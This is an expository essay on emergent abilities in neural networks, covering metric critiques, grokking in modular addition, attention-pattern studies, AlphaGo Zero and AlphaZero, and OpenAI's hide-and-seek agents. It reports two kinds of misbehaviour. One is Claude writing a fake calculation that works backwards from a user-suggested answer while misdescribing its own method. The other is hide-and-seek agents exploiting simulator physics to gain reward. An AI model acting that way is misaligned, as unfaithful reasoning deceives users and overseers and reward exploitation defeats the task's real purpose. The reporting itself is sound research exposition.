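Schaeffer and colleagues object to the sharpness and unpredictability of the published curves. They don't deny that the largest GPT-3 model could add. It got ten times as many three-digit sums right as the 13-billion-parameter model, regardless of the shape of the curve between them. They also write that large language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the published cases appear to be mirages.

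Three-digit addition still fits Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability if "present" means that the model succeeds reliably, because the small models don't. The case is much weaker if any score above chance counts, since even the small models beat chance on harder four-digit sums when tested on enough questions. The first reading is closer to what people usually mean when they say a system can add.

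### Thresholds that remain under continuous scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps that remain when the metric changes. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and ran 12 tests on copies saved throughout training. They plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

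Scores on eight of the tests improved from the start. On the other four, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Those four were MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on these four tests.

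They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they explain this convincingly. When each of four options is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% has one of 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions.

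Du and colleagues suspect that LaMDA's smooth curves hide the same thing, and that only the largest model did better than uniform guessing. Their suspicion depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled their Brier scores.

I̶n̶ any case, the MMLU and C-Eval results are good evidence that the metric doesn't explain every flat start.

 

Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics only on those two tests, so exact-match scoring could still explain the flat start on GSM8K. The multiple-choice format probably didn't cause the threshold, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the reason is the harder content of MMLU and C-Eval. Scores climb gradually once loss falls below 2.2, so the threshold marks where improvement begins, which is a weaker finding than a sudden jump from guessing to mastery. The 2.2 figure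 depends on the training text and how the developers split it into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other models.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in other models. On MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance still started flat and rose later when measured with a continuous metric based on probabilities.

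### When only a complete answer is useful

Snell and colleagues also object, more practically, that in many settings the measure people care about is all-or-nothing. A change to a program either passes its tests or fails them. A payment of £824 instead of £834 is wrong even though two of the three digits are right. In such cases exact match, unlike token edit distance, measures what the user wants.

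The effect can be very large on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes the task 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time. This improvement of less than one percentage point per step could determine whether anyone uses the model for the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that researchers who prefer an all-or-nothing metric may need a lot of test data to measure performance accurately. The system's usefulness can rise steeply while p rises gradually. It is harder to determine whether anyone could have predicted the steep rise.

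### Predicting an ability in advance

If p rises smoothly, a forecaster could measure it in small models, extend the trend and raise the result to the power L. But small errors in p become large errors in the forecast. For the 100-step task, a prediction of 97% per step implies a success rate of 5%, while 99% implies 37%. So even if p turns out to have risen smoothly, the trend in small models may have been little help in predicting success on the whole task.

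Multiple-choice accuracy brings a further difficulty. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that included everyone who wrote the "mirage" paper, traced the calculation of accuracy step by step in five families of models. The calculation starts with the log probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write. The tester then rescales the probabilities of the available options to add up to 1, and marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

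On the ARC Challenge test, log probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, this was true for only about 40%. The final step, converting probabilities to right or wrong answers, weakened the relationship further.

The rescaling does this because it makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If a model gives 0.4 to the correct option and spreads the other 0.6 evenly over three wrong ones, it answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probability of each wrong option, which can vary by many orders of magnitude even when the probability of the correct option stays the same. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel these variations.

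The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps in 2023, didn't restore the lost predictability. This qualifies the earlier paper, which described the curves under continuous metrics as smooth and predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting each wrong option separately, but they leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast an ability while all the available models were still guessing. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples move it to weaker models still. They treat performance as flat until the training loss falls to some value E, and as a straight line after that. They then fit how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

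E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants that they estimate from the data. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

On four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. In some cases the forecast was based on models trained with only a quarter of the computation at which the ability appears. So at least some of these abilities are predictable, although not by extrapolating from ordinary scores.

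A factor of four in training computation is a short range for a forecast. The largest GPT-3 model used about 13 times as much as the next largest, by Wei and colleagues' figures. Snell and colleagues also picked tests on which larger models had already succeeded. A forecaster needs to know what to test, but Ganguli and colleagues observe that some abilities stay unknown until somebody happens to give the model an input that calls for them.

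### What the sudden abilities consist of

Lu and colleagues address the nature of the abilities rather than the shape of the curves. They argue that supposedly emergent abilities reduce to in-context learning (working out a task from examples in the prompt), memory and linguistic knowledge. *From Approximation to Emergence* repeats a weaker form of this claim, limited to some abilities.

If Lu and colleagues are right, scale improves a few general skills that show up in many different tests. The abilities would still be real, since a model that picks up the task from two examples and recalls the sums of single digits can still add. But a model that relies on examples may fail when the user gives none. A long list of emergent abilities would also be poor evidence that larger models keep gaining new, unrelated ones.

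*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) addresses the criticism of all-or-nothing metrics by reporting abrupt, simultaneous changes on several continuous measures, including measures of word length and vocabulary. These measures are quite different from abilities such as addition. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that models of the same size can reliably solve a task or fail it entirely depending on their random starting weights, so a curve with one model per size may jump partly by chance. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested.

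*From Approximation to Emergence* proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it still holds when the metric, the prompt and the subset of questions are changed, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it. For addition, an obvious subset is sums that need a carry. If models learned to carry at a particular size, exact match on those sums would rise steeply at that size, while edit distance averaged over all sums might barely change. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out what it does differently once it can carry.

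## What changes inside a network when an ability appears

A scoring rule can make gradual progress look like a jump, but if a network uses a method that it did not use before an ability appeared, the network itself has changed, whatever the shape of the performance curve. Finding such a method takes a lot of work. A simpler test is to train the same model many times and see whether the results differ in kind.

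### Copies that succeed and copies that fail

Training involves chance. A number called the random seed fixes the starting weights and the order in which the network receives its data.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, using 200 random seeds at each of several sizes. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with hints that marked each digit's position, and wrote the last digit of the answer first. The researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two distinct groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

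As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size, 45% at the next and 60% at a third. Most runs fail at the second size and most succeed at the third. A researcher who trained one model per size could easily see an ability appear suddenly, although the success rate had risen steadily.

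No one-layer model could add numbers longer than those it had trained on, even when it was wide and made no mistakes on the training lengths. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs did not succeed until the models were considerably larger.

Exact-match scoring could have produced the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues also tried a continuous score, and the runs still formed two groups. The score is the loss on the worst digit of each answer, averaged over all the sums. For example, a model that gives one correct digit a probability of 0.01 and is sure of the others scores about 4.6 on that sum.

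Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team used a less direct test on existing models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10% of the data, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other scoring at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the larger model's runs scored around 25% or better.

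A model that scores 0% on a multiple-choice test isn't giving valid answers at all. This split therefore mostly reflects which runs relearned the answer format, and to a lesser extent their knowledge of the subjects. The groups also appeared in the loss, where a statistical test showed that the split was very unlikely to be due to chance.

These results complicate both sides of the argument about sudden abilities. The split remained under continuous scoring, contrary to what the metric explanation would suggest. But a small model that fails may only have had an unlucky seed, so one failure at each size is weak evidence that small models can't learn the task.

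### Learning where to look

If one copy of a model succeeds and another fails, the successful one presumably contains something the other lacks. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues identify this as a pattern of attention for a few simple tasks.

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. A unit called an attention head gives each available position a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

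weight of position j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i).

The head then uses these weights to average the information at those positions. If the weights are nearly equal, the result mixes information from the whole text almost evenly, but if one position has 95% of the weight, the result is mainly the information from that position.

Two attention heads are enough to continue a repeated sequence such as 4 7 2 9 4 7 2. One attends to the previous position, so every position also carries a record of the number before it. At the final 2, the other, in a later layer, attends to the position after the earlier 2 and copies the 9. This works for sequences that were never in the training data, because the procedure doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

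Baherwani and colleagues studied five sizes of Pythia language models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Pythia's developers saved 154 copies, or checkpoints, during each training run. The researchers counted a model as having an ability if, at the end of training, its most probable next token for a chosen prompt was correct.

To find out when the ability appeared, they tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run. If the model already succeeded there, they searched the earlier half, and otherwise the later half, halving the range each time. This takes about eight tests instead of one for each of the 154 checkpoints. It works only if the model keeps succeeding once it starts, which they confirmed. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so the search places the change within a window of that length.

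On the repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs did at 160 and 410 million parameters. The larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because probability is a continuous measure, the scoring didn't create the jump. But the checkpoints were far enough apart that a change taking several hundred steps would still look instantaneous.

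To find the cause, they gave the same prompt to the last checkpoint that failed and the first that succeeded. They then replaced one head's attention weights in the earlier model with those from the later model, changing nothing else. They repeated this for every head and selected the 16 whose replacement most changed the probability of the correct token, excluding heads that had only shifted attention to the first token. Giving the earlier model the later model's attention weights in these heads closed most of the performance gap.

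The same procedure worked on three more tasks: repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. In the last task, a head that had put much of its weight on "John" moved most of it to "Mary".

The earlier models could already use the right information once something directed them to it. The experiment doesn't show that attention explains everything, because the team chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, and attention weights that point to "Mary" already provide much of the answer. The sudden jump was also measured on single prompts. Different prompts for the same task started to work at different times, so an average over many would rise more smoothly. Still, the prompts relied on some of the same heads. In the largest model, the important heads for two copying prompts overlapped by 23%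 on average, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random.

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues designed a task with a known one. The network receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each new bit depends on three fixed positions. It is 1 if they hold an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a bit depends on positions 2, 7 and 11, and these hold 1, 0 and 1, the bit is 0. The network has to learn which positions each bit depends on.

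There are 560 ways to choose three positions from 16, and finding two of the right ones doesn't help predict the bit, because the third can still reverse the answer. This probably explains why the loss stayed flat for long stretches. It dropped each time the network learned the positions for one more output bit. During one drop, two heads that had spread their weight almost evenly shifted it to the correct positions at the same time.

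Next, the team supplied the correct pattern by adding a bonus to the scores of the right positions in every head before the scores became weights. The network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. In a harder version with eight relevant positions for each bit, it had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps without the bonus but finished in under 1,000 with it. So the arithmetic was easy to learn, and nearly all the difficulty was in finding the inputs.

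A second made-up task gave the same result. Each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells to a row, no model made progress in 10,000 steps, but with the correct attention pattern, progress began after about 100 steps. It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models, because the language models in the study all had fewer than a billion parameters and the abilities were elementary.

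### Adding by rotation

A programmer might have written the copying method, but networks also learn methods that few people would choose. Researchers have worked out one of these in unusual detail, in small networks that learned a kind of addition in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock.

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (30%) and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

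The network soon got every training sum right and nearly every test sum wrong, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After roughly 10,000 passes through the data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Earlier researchers had named this delayed success *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by turning them into angles, like positions on a clock with 113 hours. The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding these angles gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. So 9 + 5 gives 2 on this clock.

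The network doesn't add the angles directly. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, here 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. It then combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9 and 5, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. Finally, the network scores every possible answer C by

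cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

The answer 2, at 60°, scores 1, the highest possible value. The answer 3, at 90°, scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 hours, neighbouring answers would score almost the same on a single circle. The network deals with this by using five circles at once. One step along the number line is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps around, depending on the circle. Only the correct answer scores 1 on all five. If the circles counted equally, its total would be 5, and the next number up would total about −2.

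Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network depends on this. Removing everything except the five frequencies from its output scores cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. Removing the part of the internal activity that carries those frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing. When they replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle stage with simple formulas in sines and cosines, accuracy did not change.

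Once the researchers knew the trigonometric method, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and how well it would do on the training sums without those frequencies. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric method grew steadily, but test accuracy stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. Test accuracy jumped only in the last phase, when the network lost the memorised answers.

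Weight decay, a penalty for large weights that the researchers had built into training, caused the network to shed the memorised table. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than the table, so the penalty favoured it once it worked. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never grokked this task. Training and test performance improved together when there was enough training data. The researchers' choice of penalty and data therefore determined whether the network found a general method, even though they didn't prescribe one.

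The sudden improvement in test accuracy came at the end of about 8,000 passes of gradual construction that ordinary scores did not reveal. In the Pythia case, by contrast, performance on the training objective itself improved abruptly. The finding also offers little help with forecasting, because Nanda and colleagues could measure the developing method only by already knowing the five frequencies of the finished one, and they could not predict when test accuracy would jump.

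Other networks learn related methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network, given pictures of the numbers, also grokked modular addition and combined periodic features using the same trigonometric formulas. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simple networks without attention used many more frequencies than transformers, and that different training settings produced different circuits for the same task. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains the method more abstractly as representing numbers as rotations and performing one after another.

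### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Modular addition is a toy problem, and the network was trained on nothing else. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers examined ordinary addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They approximated its internal activity with a large set of "features", each tending to be active for something recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6. They traced which features influenced which others, then suppressed some to see whether the output changed as expected.

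When the model adds 36 and 59, two processes run in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be off by almost five in either direction without changing the answer, and the model uses no separate step for carrying.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This answer likely came from the many explanations of carrying that people wrote in its training text. To predict the sum in a single step, Claude needs a method that works inside the network, and the text doesn't describe one. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, says models learn "their own strategies to solve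 problems" in a form their developers can't read.

Claude's written steps can also differ from its internal computation on problems other than short sums. The researchers gave it a problem whose last step was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4 as the final answer. Claude can't work out that cosine unaided. It wrote out what looked like a calculation, but inside the network it had divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal computation.

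A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it works. Anthropic's researchers say their tracing technique also misses some of the computation, so Claude's addition may involve more than the two processes they found.

### One algorithm or many narrow rules

Adding numbers by estimating the sum and looking up its last digit is a less unified method than adding angles. Other research suggests that arithmetic in language models can be even more fragmented.

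In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic in several language models to a fairly small set of units, each of which followed a simple rule. For example, one kind of unit became active when a number in the question fell within a certain range, and made certain answers more likely. No single rule could solve a sum, but many together usually favoured the correct answer, and this explained most of the models' accuracy. The researchers call this combination a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both a general algorithm and memorisation.

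Claude's addition arguably belongs somewhere between the two. The last-digit process is exact and covers every sum with those endings, but the estimate resembles the range rules. A person who knows how to carry digits can add 40-digit numbers as well as two-digit ones, whereas rules about particular ranges don't help with numbers outside them. A general method can also have narrow limits. The network that adds on a circle handles every pair of numbers from 0 to 112, but it has no symbol for 113.

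Zhao and colleagues show how one set of examples can lead to either kind of rule. They trained small networks to turn statements into questions, as in "My unicorn does move" and "Does my unicorn move?" A network can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and every question in the training data fitted both rules. The rules give different results for "The dog that can bark will run", where the first produces "Can the dog that bark will run?" and the second produces "Will the dog that can bark run?"

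The team trained 80 networks of each size and tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. Three-layer networks scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Extra capacity made the networks more systematic but did not determine which rule they learned, and their performance on the training questions could not have shown which one it was.

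In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for the same problem in physics. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict orbits accurately. They then trained it a little further on related problems, such as working out the force on a planet. It did not learn these easily, although a network that had organised its predictions around Newton's laws should have. It behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for each task.

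That is good evidence against a Newtonian model inside the network, though it doesn't mean the orbit predictions were accurate by luck. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them by a force. The stated objective was to predict positions, and a network can do this very well without representing forces. Anyone who concluded from the accurate predictions that the network had learned Newtonian mechanics would be attributing to it an ability that nobody had tested.

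### When a new method counts as emergence

Krakauer and colleagues defend a stricter sense of "emergence" that could sort these cases. In their sense, a language model has to succeed at the task because its network has formed new coarse-grained representations. "Coarse-grained" means that a few summary quantities replace many details. The evidence could include compression, a new set of basic elements for encoding the data, or success on tasks unlike those in training.

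They insist on looking inside the network because they distinguish between two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce something complicated. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are arranged, not because it absorbed that property from its environment. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model absorbs structure from a complicated environment. The structure behind a language model's impressive behaviour may have come almost ready-made from its training text, so the behaviour alone can't show whether it formed a compact internal model. The more of that structure the text already contains, the weaker the case for emergence.

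The modular-addition network is the clearest case by this criterion. Five rotations are enough to predict its answers without reference to individual weights, the circle was not in its input, and the method works on thousands of sums that were not in its training data. Krakauer and colleagues might still hesitate, because training the network on only correct sums comes close to programming the behaviour in.

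The copying heads in Pythia also have a short description, "find what came next last time", which applies to any symbols. The description is only approximate, because many heads share the work and the heads vary from prompt to prompt. "Estimate, then fix the last digit" is a short description of how Claude adds. But Krakauer and colleagues compare the workings of such models to a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device for a simple job, and quote Anthropic's remark about the massive complexity behind even simple responses. A bag of heuristics hardly meets the criterion, because a list of all its rules is not a much shorter description. Newton's laws don't provide a compact description of the orbit network, although it might have another that nobody has found.

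Krakauer and colleagues also separate capability from intelligence. A calculator contains many efficient procedures and is far better than people at arithmetic, but it can't adapt one procedure to a new purpose. They define intelligence as solving a broad range of problems quickly and economically by modifying and reusing a few ideas. Physicists, for example, apply the inverse square law to gravity, electric charge, light and sound. In their view, language models have shown emergent capability at best.

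Krakauer and colleagues' evidence about humans includes an experiment in which people and monkeys learned associations between symbols that depended on a hidden context. Both could learn these by trial and error, and both formed a similar pattern of brain activity. In people, a spoken explanation produced the pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has shown an instruction doing the same in a language model.

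Their definition makes efficiency part of intelligence, which not everyone will accept. Under it, a system that solved a wide range of new problems using an enormous amount of computation would be highly capable but not very intelligent, however good its solutions were. For someone who wants the problems solved, the distinction matters only if it predicts where the system will fail.

Havlík thinks that the abilities of language models are emergent without any such test, because they belong to the whole network rather than to any single neuron. He also argues that no one can derive them from a description of the neurons, so the only way to find out what a network will be able to do is to train it. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls systems of this sort weakly emergent, because we can work out their large-scale behaviour only by simulating them.

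Havlík therefore considers much of the debate about emergence irrelevant. He argues that the model has acquired the ability even if a different metric changes the graph. He responds similarly to Lu and colleagues, who attribute many supposedly emergent abilities to the examples in the prompt. An example, he argues, is just another input pattern, so the network still produces whatever follows from it. This reply shows that the network produces the result, but not that it could do the task without examples.

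The modular-addition study challenges Havlík's claim that nobody can derive a network's ability from its neurons. Nanda and colleagues did so for one small network, and their formulas could replace most of its middle units without loss of accuracy. Havlík accepts that researchers can describe parts of a model in more detail, but he holds that this will never let them derive what a complex network can do. That is at least a fair description of what is currently known about large models. As a definition of emergence, however, it is too broad. A network that had only memorised a table of sums would also have an ability that no single neuron has, so calling that ability emergent would not show whether the network can add numbers outside the table.

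His argument is stronger as a claim about prediction before training. He cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by one part in ten billion can alter the outcome as much as choosing all the starting weights again. The networks that learned to form questions had the same design and kind of data and differed only in their seeds, so nobody could have predicted which of them would learn the wrong rule.

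## Strategies learned in games from winning alone

A language model's training text contains so many human methods that it is hard to tell which methods the model worked out for itself. Board games avoid this problem because the rules are exact, a program can determine the winner, and designers can leave human games out of training. If a program trained this way plays well, it can't have copied its strategy from people.

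### How AlphaGo Zero trained

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Its developers had first trained it to predict human experts' moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which they trained from random weights without any human games.

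AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). To choose a move, the program combines the network with a tree search that explores possible continuations. It runs 1,600 simulations per move. Each starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

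Q + c · p · √T / (1 + N),

where Q is the average value the search has found after that move, N is how often the search has tried it, T is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.1. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 80 times with an average value of 0.1, and B 20 times with an average of 0.3. With c = 1, A scores about 0.17 and B about 0.35, so the next simulation tries B. If B gets 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, the search's probability for B, called π, is 0.75.

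The program plays both sides of a game in this way, and the rules then determine the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training lowers the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the network's predicted value towards the actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search, so move B's probability rises from 0.1 towards 0.75. The third penalizes large weights. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better targets. A new version of the network replaced the current best in generating training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it.

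This loop makes it easier to tell which moves contributed to a win, because the network gets a separate target for every move, even though the rules score only who won.

### What the 100–0 result shows

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute its strength to a method "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

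The 100–0 score is weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems, because the two programs also had different network designs. Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same set of games and found that two design improvements each added about 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. By the usual Elo formula, a player with a 1,200-point lead wins about 999 games in 1,000, so the better design alone could have produced a very one-sided match.

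A fairer comparison used a network of the same design that learned to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Another program, AlphaGo Master, used the same kind of network and self-play training but started from human games. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days beat it 89–11. Human games were clearly unnecessary, but it is less certain whether they did any harm, since Master also used hand-written features and another way of evaluating positions.

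The designers still supplied a good deal. Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules, which let the program simulate any sequence of moves, a network structure that matched the grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. They also wrote the search. Without it, the fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. The search raised the rating to 5,185. So the designers prescribed how to look ahead, but unlike Deep Blue's engineers, they let the program learn what makes a position good.

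### Chess knowledge inside AlphaZero

Search adds a lot to AlphaGo Zero's strength, but the program's development in training suggests that it also learned a lot about Go. After three hours, it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its play showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later played new variants more often. It learned "ladders" only much later in training, although people learn these long chains of forced moves very early.

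DeepMind's AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether its chess network contained concepts that people use, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They used linear probes, simple formulas for predicting a concept from a weighted sum of the activity in one part of the network. They also tried to predict each concept from the raw board. If the network's activity predicts a concept better than the board does, the network has computed something relevant to that concept.

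This was true of many concepts. McGrath and colleagues repeated the test at many stages of training and found that early in training, the network's evaluation depended mainly on material (which pieces each side has). King safety and mobility became important predictors of the evaluation only later. Many concepts appeared at about the same point, when the program's choice of moves was also changing quickly. A second training run developed them in much the same way.

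A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it, and McGrath and colleagues say their method measures correlation, not causation. The probes also tended to reconstruct the concepts incompletely. And a search for human concepts can't find anything people don't already know.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's internal activity for directions that corresponded to plans, using the sequences of moves that its tree search considered. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI system that lacked the concept could learn and use it. They then turned these concepts into chess puzzles.

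In one position, AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the less active side of the board. Most players would capture on the active side instead, but AlphaZero's plan is the only one that keeps its advantage.

Four top grandmasters tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and were then tested again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time. The study had only four participants and compared each with their own earlier score, so part of the gain could come from practice with this kind of puzzle. They could also have learned AlphaZero's general preferences rather than the particular concept. But grandmasters can't run thousands of simulations per move, so if a few examples helped them find the right plan, at least part of AlphaZero's advantage in those positions came from an idea people can use rather than from more calculation.

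### Hide-and-seek

Chess and Go have a fixed list of legal moves, but designers of a simulated physical world can't foresee everything that is possible in it. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could push objects and lock them in place. Hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. Agents lost 10 for going too far outside the play area, but received nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

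The teams learned six strategies in turn:

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps away and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
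| About 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. Competition explains the sequence, because each new strategy made the opponents' current one fail, giving them a reason to change. Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps, and were surprised when the seekers began riding on boxes.

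That trick, which they call box surfing, works because the simulation lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent grabs the box it is standing on, both move. Packt Hub lists other exploits from OpenAI's account of the project. Some hiders pushed ramps out of the play area by abusing the contact physics, and some seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly. All of this helped the agents earn reward, but much of it would not work in a real room.

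The reward alone also wasn't enough to produce all six strategies. When Baker and colleagues removed the random walls and used one agent per team, only two appeared. During training, the part of the system that predicts future reward received information about the whole arena, including what was hidden from the agents. Without that information, agents trained with the same amount of computing never learned to defend against ramps.

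In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Before play began, while the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

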